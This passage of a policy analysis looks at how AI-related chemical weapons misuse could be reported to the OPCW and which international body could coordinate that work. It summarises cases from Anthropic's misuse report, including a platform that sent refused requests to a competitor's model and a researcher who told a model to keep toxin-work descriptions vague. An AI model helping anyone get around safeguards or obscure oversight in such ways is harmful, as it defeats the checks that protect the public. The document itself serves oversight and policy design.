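Article VII of the Convention makes each national authority the point of contact with the OPCW and other States Parties. The Convention does not require governments to report a suspicious conversation with a chatbot. They must, however, give one another legal assistance, so the American authority could contact the customer's country directly. A government that suspects another state of a violation can also ask for clarification or request a challenge inspection under Article IX. These procedures suit a serious accusation against a state, not an early sign that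 an unknown person may be looking for help.

### The OPCW group's misuse indicators

The OPCW's AI working group addressed part of this problem in Recommendation 6. It asked the organisation to develop a list of misuse indicators so that authorities in States Parties could recognise the misuse of AI. The OPCW report suggests four categories:

- getting or making scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate reason;
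- unusual patterns of requests on software that plans chemical synthesis;
- anonymous connections to such software for sensitive requests;
- rapid development of new precursors or intermediate chemicals.

The group included accidents as well as deliberate misuse, because a user may not understand the risks of a request. It suggested that the Technical Secretariat hold workshops with experts from States Parties to draw up the list. It also wanted the list updated as AI improves and governments and specialists gain experience. The training programme in Recommendation 15 could then use the list.

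The list is for governments, but companies see most of the signs. A national authority may learn that someone has bought a toxic chemical, but it cannot see what people type into synthesis software. The group proposed inviting experts from States Parties to the workshops and did not specifically mention companies. The Secretariat should invite some companies, including small vendors of chemistry software and operators of cloud laboratories, to find out which signs they can detect.

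None of the four signs proves much on its own. Drug companies routinely develop new intermediates quickly, and many people hide their identity online for privacy. False alarms can also outnumber real cases even when a filter is very accurate. For example, a service might have ten million users, ten of whom want to misuse it. A filter that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be a real case. If human reviewers then dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept all nine real cases, 59 reports would remain, about 15 per cent of them real. These numbers are invented, but they show why companies should review alerts before sending them to anyone.

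### What Anthropic published in September 2026

Some companies already publish accounts of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It runs to 154 pages, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and deals with seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, scams, conventional weapons and biological misuse. Chemical weapons are not among them. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic found no notable chemical case or decided not to publish one.

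Two of the five biological cases are relevant to the OPCW because they involve venoms and toxins, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers. In one, a researcher built a catalogue of venom components and software to redesign them, saying the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. In the other, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told the model to keep descriptions vague in progress reports. Anthropic did not claim that either researcher intended harm.

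Anthropic's filters did not stop most of this work. The company had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, but these users were specialists studying new compounds with possible medical uses. Anthropic closed the accounts because the users were in regions it does not serve. A reporting system that counted only accounts closed for weapons misuse would miss both cases.

Another case shows why a report to one regulator may not be enough. A platform that gave virologists access to Claude had a feature that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days. In the invented case, the blocked customer could likewise go to another company, which would have no warning unless the first company gave one.

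Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, partly to protect the scientists involved. It said it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but did not say whether an international treaty body was among them. The public account is useful for learning about methods, but it gives officials in The Hague too little detail to follow up a particular case.

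The company also described a 30-day search of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Reporting all of them to foreign governments as suspected weapons work would have been unfair to the researchers and would have led officials to ignore later reports.

### The monthly Syria reports

The OPCW already sends some findings to the Security Council regularly. Its Technical Secretariat reports monthly to the Executive Council on the elimination of Syria's chemical weapons programme, and the Director-General also sends each report to the UN Secretary-General, who passes it to the Security Council. Guterres (2024) forwarded the 129th report in a letter dated 26 June 2024, three days after the reporting period ended.

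The process can move that quickly because the Executive Council and the Security Council settled in September 2013 that a report would be sent each month and who would receive it. The same report also meets the requirements of several later decisions, so staff do not have to write a separate one for each. A system for reporting AI misuse would benefit from similar rules agreed in advance.

The Syria reports also show that sharing a concern does not resolve it. In July 2021, the Secretariat asked Syria to explain the unauthorised movement of two chlorine cylinders connected with the 2018 attack in Douma. The June 2024 report recorded that Syria had still not replied. Monthly updates keep such questions on the record, but people stop reading closely when much of the text stays the same. Reports on AI misuse should be issued when there are new events, with a short annual summary.

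The June report is a useful example of how to leave out detail. It told the Security Council that samples from two declared sites contained unexpected chemicals and that the Secretariat had serious concerns, but it did not name the chemicals, because diplomats could understand the problem without that information.

### Reports on laws, laboratories and nuclear material

Reporting can be slow and uneven when it depends on nearly 200 governments. Resolution 1540 called on states to send a first report on their controls by October 2004. About 185 of the 193 UN members have now sent at least one, though some took more than a decade and many have rarely updated theirs. Experts supporting the 1540 Committee enter the information in a standard table with more than 300 items per country. An extra item on AI could show which governments have laws covering chemistry software or remote laboratories.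 It would not alert anyone to a particular customer, because the reports cover laws and controls rather than individual incidents.

States Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange information every year through confidence-building measures. By 15 April, they send forms to the treaty's support unit on subjects such as high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. Participation rose from about 80 countries in 2019 to just over 100 in 2023, still less than three-fifths of the members. Small governments may have nobody to complete the forms. The support unit has no mandate to check or analyse them, so a country that spends weeks on its forms may never learn whether anyone used them.

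This suggests that a form for reporting AI misuse should be short, and that national authorities that complete it should get something in return, such as a summary of similar cases elsewhere. Most AI companies are in a few countries, so most authorities would have nothing to report and should not have to send an empty form.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Incident and Trafficking Database is the closest model for shared reporting. Since 1995, governments have used it to share information about nuclear and other radioactive material stolen, lost or found outside proper control. About 145 countries take part voluntarily, and their reports cover more than 4,000 incidents since 1993. Each country names a contact point, who completes a standard form and receives information about incidents elsewhere. The Agency publishes totals and trends but shares the detailed reports only with participants.

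The database sorts incidents into three groups: those connected with trafficking or malicious use, those where the intention is unclear, and those with no such connection. A government can therefore report a missing radioactive source without accusing anyone of a crime. Those who report AI misuse need the same freedom, since most reports will concern people whose intentions are unknown. The comparison is limited because a government can usually confirm that a radioactive source is missing, while a suspicious request leaves only a digital record, which the AI company controls.

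### A common report

A common report could combine the database's contact points with information AI regulators already collect. The table shows what such a report might contain for the blocked customer in the invented case.

| Field | Who fills it in | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Company | First request on 2 March; account closed on 4 March |
| Kind of report | Company | Attempted misuse, linked to an earlier test finding |
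| Model and access | Company | Closed model, reached through a reseller |
| Misuse indicators | Company | Repeated high-risk requests; hidden identity |
| Help given | Company | None that human reviewers could find |
| Safeguards | Company | The filter worked |
| Innocent explanations | Company, then national authority | Possible safety research; no evidence either way |
| Bodies already told | Company | US authorities and two other AI companies |
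| Relevance to the Convention | National authority | Possible prohibited purpose, not confirmed |
| Permission to share | National authority | Short version may go to all States Parties |

Several of these fields resemble the nine items that the EU code requests after a serious incident. The main change is that misuse indicators replace questions about harm and victims. The Commission published a standard template for such incidents in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Companies could adapt it instead of learning a new form. For the test finding, the company would use the same form without the customer fields.

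The company would send the report to the national authority in its home country, which would add its own assessment and forward a shorter version to the OPCW. This fits the Convention better than direct reports from companies, because the OPCW normally deals with governments. But a few authorities, chiefly those of the United States and China, would control most of the information. Each authority should publish how many reports it receives and how many it forwards, so that other States Parties can see whether it is holding most of them back.

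The original requests, the model's answers and the customer's identity would stay with the company unless police obtained them lawfully. The EU code already calls for companies to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, and the same period would make sense here. The national authority would hold the full report and the OPCW only the shorter one, so anyone who broke into the OPCW's register would find no instructions for making anything.

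Three levels of access would let the information travel without giving everyone everything.

| Level | Who can read it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Yearly totals and general lessons |
| Restricted | All national authorities, and AI institutes they approve | Misuse indicators and safeguard problems, without names or chemical details |
| Closed | National authorities handling the case and a few named OPCW staff | Countries involved, the reseller and the general type of chemical |

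### Confidentiality and trade secrets

The Convention's Confidentiality Annex would affect all three levels. A State Party can mark information it provides as confidential, and the OPCW then restricts it to people who need it for their work. The OPCW already manages different levels of access by sorting this information into three classes, from "restricted" to "highly protected". When the working group proposed better statistics on declarations, it followed the same rules and noted that the OPCW cannot publish how much of each chemical an individual country produces.

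However, the negotiators wrote the Annex mainly for information that governments provide about themselves. It allows the OPCW to release information with the consent of the State Party "to which the information refers". In the invented case, the American authority would supply a report about someone who seems to be in another country, and it is unclear which country should consent. Even releasing the yearly totals would require a decision by the Executive Council or the Conference. States Parties should settle both points before the first report arrives.

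Automatically telling the customer's government carries a further risk. Some of the researchers in Anthropic's cases worked on state-supported programmes. If a government were behind the requests, a routine notice would give it a chance to hide the evidence. The authority that receives the company's report should therefore be able to delay the notice and use the Convention's consultation procedures instead.

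Companies will worry about revealing trade secrets, especially how their filters work. Under California's law, officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, along with public safety and national security, before they pass on an incident report. A company could tell the OPCW that a safeguard failed without explaining the filter's design. It should normally fix the problem before the information goes to all national authorities, because a description of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But if the weakness affected several companies' models, the others would need a private warning immediately.

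### Keeping the number of reports manageable

The system would fail if it produced more reports than anyone could read. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter expected its rules to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If each sent two to ten chemical reports a year, the OPCW would receive 10 to 150. At half a day each, 150 reports would take 75 working days, far more than a single contact point could spare from other duties. Companies should therefore report a customer only after a human reviewer has found at least two indicators and no convincing innocent explanation. They should report an immediate threat to life straight to the police.

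Without such a threshold, public databases can include entries that are useful but are not evidence that anyone tried to make a weapon. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which draws on news articles and uses AI to summarise them, has one such entry. *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse* (2026) describes companies recruiting specialists to improve their safeguards.

Companies will also resist writing the same report several times. Californian law partly addresses this by letting the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) is similarly intended to align EU incident reporting with the OECD's common framework "wherever possible". Regulators could agree to accept the same completed form, with extra questions only where their laws differ.

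These rules would still not cover many of the companies with the most relevant evidence. A small vendor of synthesis software or a cloud laboratory may see clearer signs of chemical misuse than the maker of a general chatbot. The Secretariat could use the vendor list in the OPCW group's Recommendation 4 to identify companies to invite to report voluntarily. It could begin with a few willing companies and national authorities, send invented cases through the system, and record how long each took to reach The Hague, or where it stopped if it never arrived.

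## Who could coordinate

Even with contact points and a common report form, governments would still have to decide who should collect information about AI and chemical weapons and follow it up. They could create a central body with its own powers, set up a hub that collects and forwards information from the other bodies but gives no orders, or let the bodies deal with one another directly as a network.

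| Test | Central body | Hub | Network of direct links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could set rules, if states gave it the power | Can collect, compare and forward | Only what each body already has |
| Membership | Ideally all states, but leading AI countries might stay out | The host body's members, with others taking part by agreement | Only the two bodies on each link |
| Expertise | Must recruit both chemists and AI specialists | Needs enough of both to understand what it forwards | Stays where it is |
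| Speed | Years to create | Months, if an existing office hosts it | Weeks for a simple contact, but news may travel unevenly |
| Cost | Tens of millions of euros a year | About €1 million a year | Mostly existing staff time |
| If one state objects | It can block the founding treaty under consensus, or refuse to join | It can fight the mandate or budget, or withhold its own information | It can close its own links while the others continue |

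The costs are rough estimates. A central body with inspectors would resemble the OPCW, which spends roughly €80 million a year. The figure for a hub is based on four specialists at €180,000 each, plus €280,000 for support staff, travel and secure communications.

Only a central body could make rules for software developers, but the countries with the largest AI companies could prevent this by refusing to accept its authority.

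### Counting the channels

The usual argument for a hub is that it requires fewer channels. Connecting each of n bodies directly to every other takes n(n − 1)/2 channels. If one of them serves as the hub, each of the others needs only a channel to it, for a total of n − 1.

| Bodies | Channels in a full network | Channels with a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 |

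The difference matters less than it appears to, because many pairs of bodies have nothing to discuss. A network of ten might include the OPCW, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, the 1540 Committee, UNICRI, INTERPOL, the UN Scientific Panel, the network of AI institutes, the European Union's AI Office and the OECD. The OPCW might want a channel to each of the other nine. Perhaps eight other pairs have enough in common to need one, such as UNICRI and INTERPOL on police work, while INTERPOL and the OECD could manage without one. On this count, which is a matter of judgement, a useful network has 17 channels instead of the 45 needed to connect every pair.

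A hub might not save any work. If each channel takes half a day a month at each end, it uses 12 working days a year, so 17 channels use 204. With a hub, the nine other bodies would use a total of 54 days a year. But the hub would also have to read, check and summarise what it receives. One full-time official doing this would add about 220 days, bringing the total to about 274.

The better argument for a hub is that one office would have information from all the bodies. It could notice that two bodies were planning the same study, or that reports from three countries involved the same reseller. Officials who share information only in pairs might never make that connection.

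Relying on one office has risks, however. If a dispute over money or politics closed the hub, all nine channels would close with it, whereas the 17-channel network would still have eight if it lost the OPCW. An AI institute might also withhold a sensitive finding if it thought the hub would have to share it with every member state, and governments might suspect the hub's staff of favouring the countries that fund it.

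### The case for strengthening existing institutions

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, prefer strengthening existing institutions to creating a new central body. They call the present arrangement a weak regime complex because its institutions have some links but mostly work separately. They see two obstacles to a new body. Governments distrust one another's intentions because they regard AI as a source of economic and military advantage. International institutions also already have overlapping mandates and many more participants than when states founded them.

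They also reject the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors can track scarce materials, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and people disagree about which harms matter. An AI agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. Even the nuclear agency, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

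Part of this argument is weaker for chemical weapons, because nearly every state has already accepted a definition of the harm and an organisation to inspect for it. But getting access to companies is just as difficult.

Roberts and colleagues want institutions to align their targets, share more information, form partnerships and agree how to resolve conflicts. Their highest priority is a set of common goals from an authoritative expert body. They thought a UN body would be desirable but doubted that governments would create one, so they suggested the OECD as a stopgap for economic and social questions. The G20, a more representative group of large economies, could assign the OECD specific projects, as it has done on international tax. They were too pessimistic about a UN body, since the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel a year later, but the Panel cannot set common goals.

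Their main precedent is climate policy. After the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, governments relied less on a single central agreement and encouraged action by cities, companies and others, informed by a shared scientific panel. They admit that this approach has a weakness, since participants can avoid responsibility or break their promises. This is a serious problem in chemical security because one careless laboratory or software vendor could undermine the others' precautions.

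Brookings defends a "network of networks" by comparing it to the internet, which has no central governing body and can route traffic around a broken connection. Its example is a series of steps that nobody had to plan as a whole in advance. The G7 took up AI in 2016, and its work led to OECD principles in 2019, which the G20 then drew on. Later, the OECD and a separate partnership on AI combined their overlapping expert groups.

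Brookings also cites Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of the number of connection points. The number of channels in a full network grows in much the same way, so the large number of channels that makes a network look hard to maintain is also an argument in its favour. Whether the added value outweighs the burden depends on the information being shared. Extra channels are useful for a public report on what new models can do, but every extra copy of a sensitive chemical finding is another chance for it to leak. Brookings acknowledges that the internet's networks have spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security afterwards.

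It also predicts that the deepest cooperation will come from like-minded governments. This may suit technical work on AI models, but a ban on chemical weapons needs the cooperation of governments that dislike one another.

### The UN AI office idea

In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The office would report to the Secretary-General, support the proposed scientific panel and policy dialogue, and connect the work of UN agencies and outside organisations. The advisers reasoned that many UN bodies dealt with AI under their own mandates, but none was responsible for coordinating their work. They also discussed an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but did not recommend one at that stage.

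Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue but were more cautious about other new institutions. Brookings reports that they did not support a fund for AI training and access managed by the Secretariat. They also sidestepped a proposed body to coordinate technical standards. They agreed to an office for digital technology in general rather than a dedicated AI office. It grew out of the team of the Secretary-General's technology envoy and became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The office can introduce the OPCW to the Panel, but it has no chemists and no mandate to collect reports of misuse.

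### How three chemicals treaties came to share a secretariat

The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, which concern chemical safety rather than weapons, are an example of treaties that have merged their staff but still make decisions separately. The Basel Convention controls trade in hazardous waste. The Rotterdam Convention lets countries refuse imports of certain dangerous chemicals, and the Stockholm Convention restricts pollutants that persist in the environment.

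A joint working group, with 15 members from each treaty, met in 2007 and 2008 to plan closer cooperation. Each treaty's conference then had to adopt its recommendations separately, which took until 2009. The three conferences met together in Bali in February 2010, and a single executive secretary took charge in 2011. Since 2013, the conferences have usually met one after another in the same city. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization still provides part of the Rotterdam secretariat from Rome.

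The merger let the treaties share legal, financial and technical staff. Governments hoped to spend less on administration and more on help for poorer countries, but the savings are hard to isolate because staffing, budgets and meetings all changed in the same few years. The benefit to delegates is clearer, since they can make one trip instead of three, although they still have to cover three agendas.

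Governments could still object after the treaties began sharing staff. A few have repeatedly stopped the Rotterdam conference from listing chrysotile asbestos, although listing would require exporters to respect importing countries' decisions and would not ban the trade.

This model would be difficult to copy for AI and chemical weapons. The UN Environment Programme already administered the Basel and Stockholm conventions and shared responsibility for Rotterdam, whereas the OPCW, the biological treaty's support unit and the AI institutes have no parent organization in common. They could more easily copy the timetable, for example by holding their expert meetings on AI in the same week and city.

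### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

A hub is also less useful if governments support rival ones. In July 2025, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brazil and Serbia were also among the 29, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Chinese state television (央视新闻, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026).

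The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation has a founding agreement but is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to do so, that there were 38 founding members and that it was still working to get the organisation running (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

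Russia's government accepted the agreement later in November. It is unclear whether the agreement is now in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date it entered into force, but gives the same date for Russia's own decree. *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, in the Tehran Times, describes a first summit in Beijing, at which Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Searches found no other report of that meeting.

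China presents WAICO as a remedy for fragmentation. A commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), complained that AI governance was badly fragmented and gave developing countries too little representation. The complaint about representation is fair. But no G7 or European Union country had joined WAICO by October, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. For now, WAICO adds another forum without connecting its members to those countries.

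Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure where it fits. In June 2026, before the signing, they coded the planned organisation and 14 other AI institutions and agreements from public documents. They scored membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all states. They gave up to five points for organisation, one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. To compare priorities, they scored each theme 0, 0.5 or 1 and calculated:

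orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Institution or agreement | Orientation | Openness of membership | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as planned | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Network of AI institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
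| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and a Chinese initiative from 2023, which scored +1.5, combined universal membership with what the study considered a clear focus on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues concluded that a second centre of AI governance was forming. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made development a central goal, while six of the other seven bodies did.

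The contrast between the two groups is convincing, but the exact scores are less so. The formula adds three themes and subtracts two, so a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to all states, scored +1, only half a point below the Chinese initiative. Whether any other body shared WAICO's position therefore depends on where the cutoff is set. A body could also give safety full weight and still score +2, so the score does not show how WAICO would treat chemical misuse.

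Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently, that they did not test whether separate coders would agree, and that they chose the two main dimensions in advance. Their 15 cases, selected from more than 100, include no chemical weapons body, and they had to judge WAICO by its stated plans.

They also predicted that members would be mainly developing countries, which has been true so far, and that few would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group that began with mostly advanced economies. At least Brazil and Serbia belong to both. Such countries could carry information between the two organisations even without a formal link.

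WAICO has no known role in chemical security. China's foreign ministry says WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. This resembles the training that the OPCW's AI working group recommended, and the OPCW could offer a short course on preventing chemical misuse. But the day after the signing, Xi Jinping warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, so WAICO may be a difficult place to propose controls on chemistry software.

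### What the major powers want from the UN

The United States has been the most open opponent of central UN control of AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. He argued that international bureaucracy would hinder progress, which depended on national sovereignty. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the Scientific Panel's members. But the United States does support some international work on AI. It has begun a bilateral dialogue with China, and in the same week as Kratsios's speech, Trump proposed using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons.

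China wants the UN to have a "central and coordinating role", with decisions in the hands of member states, according to Brookings. This would give developing countries a vote and limit the influence of American companies. The position also reflects a grievance over American export controls on advanced chips. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, a Chinese delegate argued that these controls were undermining cooperation, as Roberts and colleagues recount. China sees WAICO as consistent with its position on the UN. Its foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) calls WAICO an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

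Russia also supports a central role for the UN and voted for the Panel's members. It promotes its approach through BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and bilateral talks too, Клерк.ру reports. But it does not support every coordinating body, and has had disputes with the OPCW over Syria.

European governments also backed the Panel and the Dialogue, but they do not want the UN to replace the European Union's own AI rules. They tend to see the UN as a place to share evidence and hold discussions, and the EU as the source of binding regulation. A hub fits this position better than a global regulator does.

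These differences make a UN regulator for AI very unlikely in the near future. They are a smaller obstacle to a hub for chemical questions, because the United States, China, Russia and every EU member already belong to the OPCW. Such a hub would need to present its work as part of the chemical weapons ban, not as a first step towards governing AI in general.

### Which body could be the hub

The OPCW has the best case for coordinating. It has chemists, laboratories, a legal mandate on chemical weapons and rules for handling confidential information. If one state objects, its members can still decide by a two-thirds majority. But it has too few AI specialists and no authority over software companies, and its members are bitterly divided. The only UN members outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel's absence matters most here because the country has a large technology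 industry.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs is better connected across types of weapons. It hosts the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, supports the 1540 Committee and maintains the list of experts whom the Secretary-General can call on to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. It would be a good host for meetings between the chemical and biological sides, since neither would have to join the other's organisation. But it would be a poor place to send reports about suspicious customers, because it has no inspectors or chemical laboratories and companies would have little reason to trust it with trade secrets.

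The Scientific Panel has the strongest claim to expertise in AI and could give every treaty body the same account of what new models can do. But it reviews research and does not handle live cases. Its mandate is also non-military, so a report that began with a terrorist suspect would fall outside its remit if an army turned out to be involved.

The most workable arrangement would therefore make the OPCW a hub for chemical questions only and keep direct links between the bodies that need them. An AI contact point in the Technical Secretariat could coordinate on chemical questions on a small scale before anyone paid for a team of four. The Panel would supply general evidence on AI, and the disarmament office would pass relevant findings to the biological treaty and the 1540 Committee.

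The OPCW would need clear forwarding rules to earn the other bodies' trust. The sender should choose the recipients when it submits a report, and the OPCW should forward it within a fixed period, perhaps five working days. Reports should not need member states' approval, because that would give every government a veto. If the OPCW missed the deadline, the sender could send the report directly to the recipients.
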